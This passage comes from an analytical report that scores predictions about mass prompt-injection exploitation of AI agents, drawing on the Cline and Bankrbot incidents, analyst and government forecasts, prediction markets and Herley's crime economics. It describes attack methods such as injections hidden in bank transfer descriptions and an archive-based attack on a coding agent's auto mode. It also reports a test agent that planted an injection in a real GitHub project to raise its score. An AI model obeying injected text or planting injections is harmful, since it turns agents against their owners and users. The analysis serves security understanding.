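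The argument gives no date for a disaster and no estimate of how quickly the risk grows. Years without a disaster don't in themselves raise the risk, though Willison implied that they do when he said in January that "we're due" one. The risk grows only if those years make people confident enough to do more dangerous things.

Every shuttle launch tested the O-rings by putting them under load, even if people drew the wrong lesson from it, but an agent that no criminal has tried to hijack hasn't been tested. Rehberger's point about false confidence is therefore stronger for agents than it was for the shuttle. The prediction of a disaster is weaker, because a seal can fail without anyone wanting it to, while an injection needs a person who expects to gain from it. Companies could become extremely careless and still go years without a disaster if criminals had easier ways to make money.

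A quiet year therefore can't count as evidence against the argument and shouldn't count as evidence for it. Rachitsky compared the situation to a turkey that is most confident just before Thanksgiving, but confidence often isn't followed by disaster.

### Were there too few agents to attack?

Sander Schulhoff runs competitions in which people try to trick AI systems, and large AI companies have sponsored them. In December 2025 he discussed the lack of disasters on the Lenny's Podcast episode *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, read him a statement by Alex Komoroske, another critic of AI security, that the only reason there had been no massive attack was "how early the adoption is, not because it's secured". Schulhoff completely agreed. He argued that an attacker who tricks a chatbot gets some embarrassing text, and that few companies had yet deployed agents that could do real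 damage.

Schulhoff expected this to change soon: "I think we'll start to see those real world harms in the next year." The Cline hijack followed in February and the Bankrbot theft in May, so he was right with months to spare. Like Proofpoint's forecast of "initial attempts" in 2025, his prediction came true partly because it was modest. He predicted only the first harms, not the catastrophe that Willison predicted.

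His explanation is harder to assess. If a shortage of agents had held attackers back, attacks should have increased as agents spread. Public evidence did rise from level 3 to level 4 within two months of the interview. But OpenClaw should have given attackers plenty of opportunities, because it combined private data, strangers' messages and the power to act, and gained hundreds of thousands of users in a few months. Willison said in April that there had been no complete disaster, though he said some people had lost Bitcoin wallets, without giving cases or blaming injection. He thought one reason was that the underlying model, Claude Opus, usually detects when a message tells it to do something unsafe.

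So early adoption was probably one reason for the lack of mass exploitation, but not the only one. Komoroske's version of this explanation is also hard to disprove, because nobody has specified how many agents there must be before adoption stops being early.

Schulhoff sells a course on AI security, but he is critical of the companies in the previous section. He said that guardrails, the filters many of them offer, don't work and that their revenue would dry up within a year. He also expected no "significant progress" in that time on making models resist such attacks. That prediction looks doubtful now that even Willison accepts that injection has become much harder.

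### The case for expecting less

Few independent researchers have publicly predicted that mass prompt injection exploitation wouldn't happen. This is unsurprising, since a blog post predicting an uneventful year isn't very interesting to read.

Schulhoff himself gives the best precedent for doubting these warnings. For years, researchers warned that an attacker could put tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car would no longer recognize it. The attack was possible, but, as he said, "it just never really ended up being a problem", because nobody went to the trouble. He thinks agents are different because the consequences of tricking one are immediate. The more important difference may be that tricking an agent can earn the attacker money, which taping a stop sign does not. An agent with a wallet can pay a thief directly, as Bankrbot did.

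The most confident optimists work for Anthropic, which sells agents. In July 2026 Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". At a conference around the same time, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". When the company published its test of 720 failed attempts, Thariq Shihipar joked that the title should have been "defeating the lethal trifecta". These are claims about current defenses, not forecasts, but if they are right, they weaken Willison's forecast for the year.

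Willison was not persuaded. He suggested an attack in which a third-party software package tells the agent to run another program before testing the code. The instruction looks like ordinary setup advice, but the program steals data. Later in August, Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said works 80% of the time. It gets Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking line of code, which loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

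A reader then objected that this wasn't prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". The distinction could affect many forecasts. If models become good at ignoring strangers' instructions, attackers may instead prepare files and programs that trap an agent while it follows its owner's instructions. Coding agents could then cause serious losses even if the optimists are right about prompt injection.

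### The scores

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Attacks "might cause immediate harm to users" | Cannot be scored | "Might", and no date |
| Willison, about every six months from 2023 | A headline-grabbing attack is "coming soon" | Cannot be scored | "Soon" is not a date, though he counts these as misses |
| Willison on Screaming in the Cloud, summer 2025 | A "headline grabbing security breach" within six months | Did not come true by its date | The Cline hijack came at least four days too late, and he doesn't count it |
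| Rehberger on Embrace The Red, December 2025 | The AI industry "risks repeating" the failures behind Challenger | Cannot be scored | No date or threshold |
| Schulhoff on Lenny's Podcast, December 2025 | "Real world harms in the next year" | Came true | Cline in February 2026, Bankrbot in May |
| Schulhoff on Lenny's Podcast, December 2025 | No "significant progress" on resistance to attacks in the next year | Cannot be scored | No threshold, though the evidence leans against him |
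| Willison, January 2026 | A "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security in 2026 | Still open, nearly due | No known event is a close enough match |

### Has Willison's disaster happened?

The last verdict needs some defense, because 2026 produced several candidates.

| Event in 2026 | Did an injection cause it? | Was a coding agent involved? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline release, February | Almost certainly | Yes | An unwanted program on some developers' computers |
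| Bankrbot theft, May | Yes | No | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Instagram takeovers, reported in June | No | No | Loss of high-profile accounts |
| Binance theft, October | None described | Unclear | About $6.3 billion |

The Cline incident comes closest to fulfilling Willison's prediction. He recorded it on January 6, and three weeks later someone planted an injection for a coding agent that had far too much power. The attacker gained the ability to publish through npm, one of the two package registries Willison had named in his worst case. The company had ignored a warning, as happened before the Challenger disaster. If a forecast should get credit for identifying the mechanism, Willison deserves a good deal of it.

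The hijacked release did too little damage to count as the predicted disaster. In the Challenger comparison, it corresponds to one of the earlier launches, when a bad seal happened to hold. Willison evidently agrees. When he wrote about the hijack on March 6, he was relieved that the attacker had taken no more dangerous steps, and in both April and May he said that the disaster still hadn't come. Darktrace gets credit for the same incident because it had predicted only a "major story".

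The Bankrbot theft is the clearest case of a criminal making money from an injection, but the amount stolen was well under a million dollars and the case involved a trading bot. The Instagram case got more attention. Hackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to link a victim's account to a new email address, and it did. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, and he was right, because Meta had given the assistant the power to reassign accounts and the attackers didn't need to override anything.

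Another alarming incident occurred in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well agents could hack with their safeguards off and internet access. One agent mistook a real GitHub project for part of the exercise, tried to get malicious code into it, and hid an injection there for other coding agents to read. The institute knows of no resulting harm. A model planted the injection in pursuit of a test score, so this was not the kind of disaster or crime Willison had in mind.

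The Binance theft is the only candidate on the scale of the Challenger disaster. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* adds that after the attackers used the internal AI tool to reach two more engineers, they found the token, a kind of digital key, that later let them push through the fraudulent transactions. The tool therefore helped the attackers, but no prompt injection is known. Willison does not appear to have claimed the theft as the disaster he predicted. If the investigators find an injection, the theft would exceed his million-dollar mark more than six thousand times over, and the January forecast would depend on whether the tool was a coding agent.

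## Forecasts by analyst firms, government agencies and prediction markets

Analyst firms, intelligence agencies and prediction markets give numbers or probabilities fairly often, whereas the security companies and researchers scored so far almost never did. A number makes a forecast testable only if someone can later measure the same thing.

### A quarter of all breaches

In October 2024 Gartner (2024), a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that by 2028 "25% of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI agent abuse". Its explanation included outsiders and disgruntled employees who "create AI agents to carry out nefarious activities", so the forecast covers attackers' own agents as well as hijacked ones. Gartner didn't mention prompt injection, and the forecast could come true without any if criminals make enough use of systems like ARTEX, whose agents break into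 networks.

By June 2026, Gartner had changed its wording and expected 25% of breaches to "vector through agent-based attack surfaces" by 2028 (Gartner, 2026). It blamed poor machine identities (the accounts and keys that software uses to prove what it is) and a lack of controls that take context into account. The new forecast seems to count breaches through weaknesses in the victim's agents, which is a different quantity from the one in the 2024 forecast. Both are unlikely to come to 25% in the same year.

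Still, a result near zero would clearly show this forecast to be wrong, though a result around 20% or 30% would be disputed over definitions. Investigators examine large numbers of breaches every year, and a quarter of a sample of 10,000 would be 2,500 cases. They could hardly overlook that many, even if their reports had no category for agents. The few losses from hijacked agents known so far are nowhere near a quarter of all breaches.

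### More than half of an unknown number

Gartner's other forecast does name prompt injection. Its *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* report on AI security predicted that through 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit access control issues (failures to limit what a person or program is allowed to do), "using direct or indirect prompt injection as an attack vector". The forecast dates from October 2025 at the latest, when *Astrix Recognized in the 2025 Gartner Emerging Tech Impact Radar* (Mogilevsky, 2025) cited it on the blog of a security vendor listed in the report.

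It has a percentage, a deadline and a named technique, and it still can't be scored. Here are three invented outcomes for the whole period:

| Successful attacks on agents | Attacks that used injection | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | True |
| 10 million | 6 million | 60% | True |
| 10 million | 4 million | 40% | False |

Gartner's forecast is about how attackers will divide their efforts among methods, so it does not predict how many attacks there will be. It could be right if there were only ten attacks in the world, or wrong despite four million successful prompt injections if other methods had grown faster.

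Even the share is impossible to calculate, because nobody publishes a count of all successful attacks on agents. It also depends on how attacks are counted, which Gartner never specified. Of three cases from 2026, injection figured in the Cline release and the Bankrbot theft but not in the Instagram takeovers, which makes 67%. But the Instagram hackers took over more than one account. If each stolen account is a separate attack, two accounts are enough to bring the share down to 50%, which is no longer "over 50%".

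Public incident databases are a poor substitute for a count of actual incidents because they can include forecasts. In an April 2026 press release, Gartner (2026) predicted that minor security incidents in companies' AI applications would rise by 2028. The OECD's incident monitor then created an entry for the prediction, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026).

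The wording of the over-half forecast has also changed. In August, Gartner (2026) expected over half of successful attacks on agents to exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections by 2029", which could mean the share in that year alone, whereas "through 2029" covers the whole period. In the announcement of an October briefing, *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026), Gartner called injection "a primary attack vector" in these attacks. There can be several primary vectors, so this version no longer requires any particular share of the attacks to involve injection.

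Gartner can do better. Its April forecast was that by 2028, 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. That includes a starting figure and a threshold, and a survey could repeat the measurement, because companies can list their applications. It leaves "minor" vague and covers incidents of every kind, so it can't be used to score prompt injection. (Applications that keep no logs will also look admirably safe.)

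Gartner's *Predicts 2026* contains a more typical forecast, that through 2027 abuses of "task-driven" agents will cost four times as much as abuses of multi-agent systems. This ratio would hold whether the losses were $4 and $1 or $4 billion and $1 billion. A page promoting the report put the forecast under the heading "AI Agent Abuses Will Spike", which doesn't follow from the ratio. In the title of a March 2026 release, Gartner (2026) predicts that AI applications will drive half of all incident response work by 2028, which is another share of a total that nobody publishes.

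Gartner is far more exact about spending. In its August release, it put AI security spending at $2.835 billion in 2026 and $4.783 billion in 2027, broken down by product type, and cited the over-half forecast as a reason for the growth. Gartner sells research rather than security software, but security vendors find such figures useful. Palo Alto Networks displays the over-half forecast on a page that also advertises its AI security platform.

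### Forrester's breach and the people fired for it

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, made a prediction with a shorter deadline. Its *Predictions 2026* said that an agentic AI deployment would "cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". For the prediction to come true, the breach, its disclosure and the dismissals must all happen in 2026.

Forrester's prediction could come true without an attacker. Forrester explained that agents without proper guardrails may sacrifice accuracy for speed, especially when they deal directly with customers, and did not mention prompt injection. A customer-service agent that emailed one client's records to another by its own mistake would fit the prediction.

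On a broad reading, the predicted breach happened with the Cline release in February. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester*, an article on the prediction, describes the event as a "publicly disclosed data breach", and Cline reported that no user data had been stolen. The Instagram takeovers may fit this stricter definition better, since the hackers gained control of other people's accounts. But the hackers did not need injection, so the prediction has less to do with injection when a breach is defined more strictly.

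Nobody is publicly known to have been fired over either incident. Companies rarely announce why an employee left, so this condition may have been met without the public knowing. Requiring a dismissal also makes the prediction less likely to come true than it looks. If a breach of this kind had a 90% chance, and publicly known dismissals then had a 20% chance, the whole prediction would have had an 18% chance. The verdict is "Still open, nearly due".

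*Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (SecurityBrief New Zealand, 2025) described Forrester's prediction as a forecast of the *first* public breach from agentic AI. Forrester's own summary doesn't include the word "first". Adding it makes the prediction harder to satisfy, because a qualifying breach in late 2025 would have made it false, whatever happened in 2026.

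### Government warnings

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two posts about language models on August 30, 2023. In one, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R wrote that "the risks from malicious prompt injection will grow" as companies use the models to pass data to other applications and services. This was a firm prediction about risk, which can grow for years without an attack, and the post gave no date or amount. National Technology News turned it into a forecast of more attacks in its headline, *AI chatbots will drive up prompt injection attacks, warns NCSC*, though the article repeated the original wording.

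The other post, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, described a scenario in which a bank gives its customers an AI assistant. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference line. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the transactions, and the hidden text makes it send the customer's money to the attacker. David C called this "easy to imagine" but did not say that it would happen.

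Something similar happened 32 months later in the Bankrbot theft. No bank was involved, but the weakness was the same, because a system that could make payments followed instructions in a stranger's text. David C also wrote that early developers had already seen attempted injections, but didn't describe them as criminal, which supports the earlier estimate that 2023 may have ended at level 2.

In a December 2025 post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C came closer to predicting mass exploitation. But his sentence about a wave of breaches was conditional, and he wrote only that the wave "may follow". The prediction is impossible to score because if no wave comes, developers may have heeded the warning, and even if they ignored it, he had said only that a wave was possible. This is not a criticism, since a safety notice is meant to help prevent the harm it describes.

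The post also did not describe the danger as imminent. If prompt injection followed the pace of SQL injection, which took more than a decade to peak, it would peak in the mid-2030s. *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), from the British trade association ADS, kept the word "could" when describing the risk of large-scale breaches.

The NCSC also publishes formal intelligence assessments. Its January 2024 assessment made no forecast about prompt injection because it expressly excluded threats to AI tools. A new assessment in May 2025, covering the period to 2027, included them. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, it said that companies were connecting AI to their systems and data and that attackers "will almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector", with direct and indirect prompt injection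 among the techniques.

This is the only government forecast here that can be given a Brier score. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means a probability of about 95% or more. The predicted event had occurred by February 2026, with the Cline release, so a forecast of 95% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, which is close to perfect. But the forecast was almost sure to come true, because attackers had more than two years and could have fulfilled it without any injection, by using the ordinary software vulnerabilities on its list of techniques.

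Agencies elsewhere mostly gave advice. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) joined the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in releasing guidance on AI agents. As quoted by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the guidance told organizations to assume that such systems "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritize reversibility over efficiency. In Ireland, NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI risk assessment 2026* (2026) warned public bodies that AI gives attackers more to target. Both documents are sensible, but neither makes a forecast that can be scored.

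| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin R, August 2023 | Risks from malicious injection "will grow" | Cannot be scored | No date, and risk is not an event |
| Gartner, October 2024 | AI agent abuse behind 25% of enterprise breaches by 2028 | Still open | Only a clear miss would be easy to recognize |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Attackers "will almost certainly exploit" AI connected to company systems by 2027 | Came true | Cline, February 2026 (Brier score 0.0025 or lower) |
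| Gartner, by October 2025 | Over half of successful attacks on agents through 2029 will use injection | Cannot be scored | Nobody counts the attacks |
| Forrester, October 2025 | In 2026 an AI agent causes a public breach and dismissals | Still open, nearly due | A breach, but no known dismissals |
| David C, December 2025 | A wave of breaches "may follow" | Cannot be scored | "If" and "may" |

### What people have bet on

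Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket do not appear to have hosted any question about how much damage prompt injection would cause. Prediction markets ought to be the best source of scorable forecasts, because a bet needs a deadline and a rule for deciding who won. On Manifold, anyone can write a question and others bet on it with play money, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Polymarket uses real money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without betting.

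In the nearest market, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, traders bet on when a leading AI model that anyone can download will reliably resist both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The standard is roughly the reliability of Linux or the Chrome browser: no research papers showing how to break the model, general agreement that breaking it is hard, and some time since its release. In September 2025, when only seven people had traded, the market put the chance at 22% by January 1, 2026, 51% by January 1, 2027, and 83% by 2030. No model was publicly known to have met the standard by the first date. A "no" gives the 22% forecast a Brier score of about 0.05, but one result from seven traders proves very little.

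Other questions concern AI damage in general or related kinds of crime. The table gives the score each forecast would receive under either answer.

| Question | Probability | Participants | Score if "no" | Score if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI loss of control causes over $100 million in damage in 2026 (Manifold) | 25% in May 2026 | 26 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| AI agent seriously damages a company worth over $10 billion in 2026 (Manifold) | 21% | 7 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
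| AI impersonation on social media costs large US companies $50 million in 2026 (Manifold) | 74% | 6 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Crypto hacks exceed $1 billion in 2026 (Polymarket) | 96% | Not stated | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 (Metaculus) | 80% in January 2025 | 136 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

It isn't always clear whether a prompt injection would count toward a market's resolution. In Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, "loss of control" includes an AI system operating in ways its developers did not intend. A hijacked agent fits that definition, though the rest of the description, which Manifold labels as AI-generated, suggests a runaway AI. A month earlier the market's price had been 22%, with 23 traders, so opinion had barely moved.

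The question about a company worth over $10 billion, also on Manifold, covers agents that insiders switched on for a harmless purpose and excludes any that a person deployed to do damage. If a stranger's email made a customer-service agent harm its owner, bettors could reasonably argue for either yes or no. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* is similarly unclear about whether an AI system that follows a thief's instructions has malfunctioned.

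Traders noticed the same problem with a Manifold question on whether ten agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would be "jailbroken" into revealing sensitive information by March. One trading team, which described itself as three Moltbook agents, said that ten would be hard to reach if "jailbroken" meant deliberate attacks, but "trivially achievable" if it included agents with badly written instructions. The team bet on "yes" at 57%. Another user asked the team for examples of the leaked keys.

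The Polymarket question avoids such disputes because, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, its answer comes from a public tally of cryptocurrency thefts kept by the data site DefiLlama. The Binance theft exceeds the threshold by itself, so the answer is effectively "yes" and the 96% price scores 0.0016. If that price dates from after the theft, it took no foresight. No comparable tally exists for prompt injection, but a question can be well defined without one. Manifold's *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+* lists the kinds of documents that count, such as company filings and reports by major news outlets, and includes only losses that have already occurred.

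### A question that could have been scored

With those rules as a model, someone could have posted the following in December 2025: *Will prompt injection cause a single victim to lose at least $1 million in 2026?* The amount is the one Willison mentioned in April 2026. The question would need these rules:

- **Cause.** An AI system read text from an outsider and followed an instruction in it. The attack doesn't count if the outsider already controlled the system or the account it was running under.
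- **Loss.** Only money or other assets that left the victim's control between January 1 and December 31, 2026 count, at their value on the day and before any recovery. Cleanup costs and damage to reputation don't.
- **Evidence.** The victim, a court, a regulator or a firm that investigated the theft must publicly identify the injection as a cause.
- **Deadline.** The evidence must appear by June 30, 2027. Otherwise the answer is "no".

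The extra six months allow time to investigate thefts that happen late in the year. The question can also be resolved without a security company continuing to publish a particular statistic. As of early December 2026, the answer looks likely to be "no". The Bankrbot thief took too little, the Cline attacker took no money, and nobody has described an injection in the Binance theft. If the answer is "no", a forecaster who said 80% will score 0.64 and one who said 10% will score 0.01. Binance's investigators could still change the answer if they find an injection before the deadline. With a threshold of $100,000, the answer would have been "yes" in May.

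## Why most dates were too early, and what the forecasters got right

Golan and Harmonic Security expected attackers to do real harm through prompt injection in 2024, and were more than a year too early. Willison, who had no security product to sell, was also too early, so salesmanship can't be the whole explanation. Most of the forecasters, whatever they sold, relied on some version of the same argument:

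1. Language models can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction.
2. This flaw is easy to exploit.
3. Nobody has fixed it.
4. Valuable systems are within a stranger's reach.
5. Therefore criminals will soon exploit it on a large scale.

The premises were mostly sound, or became so, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

| Claim | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | True | True |
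| It is easy to exploit | True in demonstrations | Much harder against the newest models |
| Nobody has fixed it | True | True, though defenses have improved |
| Valuable systems are within reach | Mostly false | True |
| Criminals will soon exploit it on a large scale | Wrong for at least three years | Hasn't happened yet |

### Testing the premises

Greshake and colleagues showed in early 2023 that the flaw existed and was easy to exploit, at least for them, since their prompts worked despite spelling mistakes. But a researcher can choose one product, try variations until something works, and stop after a single success, while a criminal needs an attack that works on strangers' systems often enough to cover its costs. There is little public evidence that this is easy. When Zscaler tested the trap with the $3 license key, four of 26 models paid. A thief who set the same trap would fail with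 most models, and usually wouldn't know which model an agent was running.

The claim that nobody had fixed the flaw has held up best. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traced all four attacks to the same flaw. One attack targeted Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported on tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps.

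Some vendors now concede the point. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, as saying in December that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". The admission is candid, though the article's title suggests that it is also convenient for the company. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

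The weakest premise in 2023 was that attackers could already reach valuable systems. Schulhoff pointed out that few agents could yet do real damage. That changed gradually as people gave agents access to their mail, code and money, so forecasters who assumed in 2023 that it had already happened were bound to set the date too early.

### Why a working attack can go unused

Even if every premise is true, a criminal may have no reason to act. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, listed three things that a criminal who wants money must do: choose a target, break in, and turn the access into cash. He observed that security research had concentrated on breaking in. Most forecasts about prompt injection have the same bias, because they start from proofs of concept. A researcher who demonstrates an attack has picked the target in advance and doesn't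 need to make money from it.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why many ordinary internet users with bad passwords keep their accounts. One survey at the time found that 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If a system were only as strong as its weakest link, as security people often say, anyone with a bad password should lose their account sooner or later.

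They answer that a criminal who runs a mass attack pays to attack everyone but earns money only where every step succeeds. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. A program can find the dog's name for 1% of those people, and the bank username for 1% of those whose dog's name it found. The attack then opens one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try this, they all break into the same few accounts and share the proceeds. Someone with such a password would be an easy victim for a criminal who knew about it, but finding that person costs more than the account is worth.

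The same multiplication applies to prompt injection. A criminal might send a million emails, each with a hidden instruction to make a payment. If one recipient in 100 has an assistant that reads email, one in 100 of those assistants can make payments, and one in ten of those obeys, ten emails succeed. A few years later, one recipient in ten has an assistant and one in ten of the assistants can make payments, so 1,000 emails would succeed if the assistants were still as likely to obey. If better training has cut obedience to one in 100, 100 succeed. That is a tenfold increase, whereas a forecaster would have expected a hundredfold increase from adoption alone, or a decline from the models' resistance alone.

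Under Herley's condition, 100 successes are enough only if the average gain per attack, counting failures, exceeds the average cost. Mass email can meet this condition with a very low success rate because doubling the number of recipients adds little to the cost.

An attacker who has to spend effort on each victim needs a good way to choose them. If one potential target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, they have to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. In the two confirmed losses of 2026, the attackers hardly had to search for a target. Bankrbot accepted commands in public on X, and the person who attacked Cline had apparently seen a researcher's public tests of the same attack.

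This theory is better at explaining why an attack goes unused than at predicting when that will change. Herley mentioned ransomware only as another "possible strategy" for making money, and gangs have since built a large business on it. The theory also applies only to criminals who want money, and the Cline attacker doesn't seem to have wanted money.

### What a hijacked assistant was worth

Herley wrote that turning access into money is "a lot harder than it looks". Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords needed money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule was useful only once or twice before the transfers started to bounce. Herley concluded that a shortage of mules, not of passwords, limited this kind of theft. That shortage helps explain why criminals reportedly sold stolen credentials for a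 tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

Many forecasters skipped this difficulty by assuming that a hijacked assistant could do something worth paying for. In David C's 2023 scenario, a hijacked banking assistant sent a customer's money to a thief. In 2026 the security company Blue41 tried a very similar attack on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and puts an injection in the description of the transfer. When the victim asks to see recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and presents a personalized phishing message. David C had correctly predicted how the attack would get in, but in his scenario the assistant sent the money itself, while Bunq's only delivered a message. That message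 would have been unusually convincing because it came from inside the bank's app, but the thief would still have needed the victim to fall for it.

Google noted that models' unreliability was another obstacle. A model that lost track of its user's task halfway through would probably lose track of an attacker's task too. Forecasters paid less attention to how often assistants failed at tasks than to how easily they could be tricked.

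Cryptocurrency removes one obstacle for attackers because victims generally can't reverse a payment. That probably helps explain why the Bankrbot theft and Zscaler's $3 license key both involved cryptocurrency.

### Criminals already had methods that worked

Criminals compare prompt injection with phishing, stolen passwords and malware, which already make them money, but most forecasters compared it with doing nothing.

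Proofpoint gave this as the reason criminals had changed so little, but called it "our speculation". It expected more of them to try injection once there were more AI applications worth attacking. Google's explanation was similar: attackers weigh what an attack requires against what it gains them, and indirect injection used to seem "exotic and difficult". Neither company presented evidence about how criminals make these decisions.

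The known crimes fit the explanation fairly well. The Binance thieves stole billions after holding fake job interviews, and the criminals behind Barracuda's email added an injection to an otherwise conventional phishing attack. In both confirmed losses, there was no person to phish at the point of attack, because Cline's helper sorted bug reports and Bankrbot carried out orders automatically. If criminals prefer to deceive people where they can, injection should become common first in systems that nobody is watching. Two cases are too few to confirm this, but it can be tested, unlike the broader claim that criminals had something better to do, which fits any quiet year.

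Criminals were also slow to change their business in response to other AI tools. *The Sutton effect* reports on a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, which found that vibe coding had changed cybercrime little so far. The article adds that criminals had long since automated much of the low-level work, and that they will adopt anything that works.

That study shouldn't reassure defenders much, because it covered only the early impact of these tools, and criminals can ignore a new tool for a long time and then adopt it quickly. By November 2026 Darktrace was finding traces of ARTEX, the system of hacking agents, in its customers' networks.

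### Predictions that no event could refute

Some forecasters avoided being too early by never giving a date, so nothing could prove them wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. If someone had warned him that a criminal would guess it, they could still say that it hadn't happened yet.

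An undated claim is even emptier with "can" in place of "will", because it then means only that the event hasn't been ruled out. Vague conditions, such as Herley's example of "a sufficiently motivated attacker", can have the same effect, because if no attack comes, the forecaster can always say the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

If a company adds a defense because of an unfalsifiable warning, no amount of experience can persuade it to drop that defense. The company also cannot rank such defenses by importance, because it has no measured effects to compare. A security team with a limited budget has to choose between a filter for injections, better login protection and staff training. A warning that attacks are inevitable does not help it choose, since attacks are probably inevitable in all three areas.

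Herley's remedy is to state what would prove a claim false. For prompt injection, someone might predict that over the next two years, companies whose agents can read strangers' email and make payments will report more thefts than similar companies whose agents need a person's approval to pay. The prediction would be wrong if the first group reported no more thefts than the second.

An undated warning can still be true and useful, and a precaution that costs almost nothing is often worth taking without a forecast. But warnings that run less risk of being wrong are also less helpful for deciding how much to spend.

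### Six quiet half-years

A repeated prediction can be tested in a way that a single one can't. By April 2026, Willison's recurring prediction had gone about six half-years without coming true. He attached no probabilities to it, so we can instead compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who gives such a disaster a 50% chance in each half-year and one who gives it 10%.

If the chance of mass exploitation is p in each half-year, and the half-years are independent, the chance of n half-years in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For six half-years, that is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, if p is 50%, and 0.9⁶, or 53%, if p is 10%. Six half-years without mass exploitation are therefore about 34 times as likely if p is 10% as if it is 50%.

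How far this should change someone's mind depends on where they started. A person who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now be about 97% sure of the lower one. A person who began by favoring 50% at odds of ten to one should now favor 10%, at odds of a little over three to one. (The result doesn't show that 10% is correct. A rate of 2% would make the silence more likely still, at 89%.)

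The calculation assumes that the chance stayed the same for three years, but it should have risen as agents spread and gained new powers. Suppose that it started at 1% and doubled every half-year, to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The chance of six quiet half-years would then be 49%, almost the same as if the risk had held steady at 10%, so we can't tell from the past which happened. But the chance for the next half-year would be 64% if the risk is still doubling and 10% if it is steady.

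So three quiet years are poor evidence that the coming year will be quiet. This supports Rehberger's warning that companies confuse a lack of successful attacks with good security. But if the risk did start at 1% and double, anyone who predicted in 2023 that a disaster would come within six months badly overestimated the risk at the time. Forecasters who use rising risk to defend their latest warning therefore have to concede that their first few were wrong.

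### How much underreporting can excuse

Another defense is that attacks happened but the public never heard of them. Suppose only 30% of disasters become public. A forecaster who puts the chance of a disaster in any half-year at 50% should then expect a publicly known one in 15% of half-years, and a forecaster who puts it at 10% should expect one in 3%.

| Share of disasters that become public | Six quiet half-years if the chance is 50% | Six quiet half-years if the chance is 10% | How strongly the silence favors 10% |
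|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 53% | About 34 to 1 |
| 30% | 38% | 83% | About 2 to 1 |

So much is kept secret that the lack of publicly reported attacks is only weak evidence that none happened. But forecasters who predicted a headline-grabbing attack can't use secrecy as a defense, because the public would have heard about such an attack. The first row is the right one for that prediction.

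A forecast of mass exploitation could still be right if the thefts went unreported, but a large number of thefts would be hard to keep secret. If criminals had carried out 1,000 thefts, and each had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about one in 23,000. The thefts would have to be much harder to notice than that, or all hidden for the same reason. Payments of $3 might go unnoticed, but large thefts from companies probably wouldn't.

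Herley pointed out that attacks on millions of people are very visible, because they reach defenders and rival criminals as well as victims. A criminal could hide a few carefully chosen attacks, but emails from a mass campaign would soon end up in a security company's collection, as Barracuda's example did.

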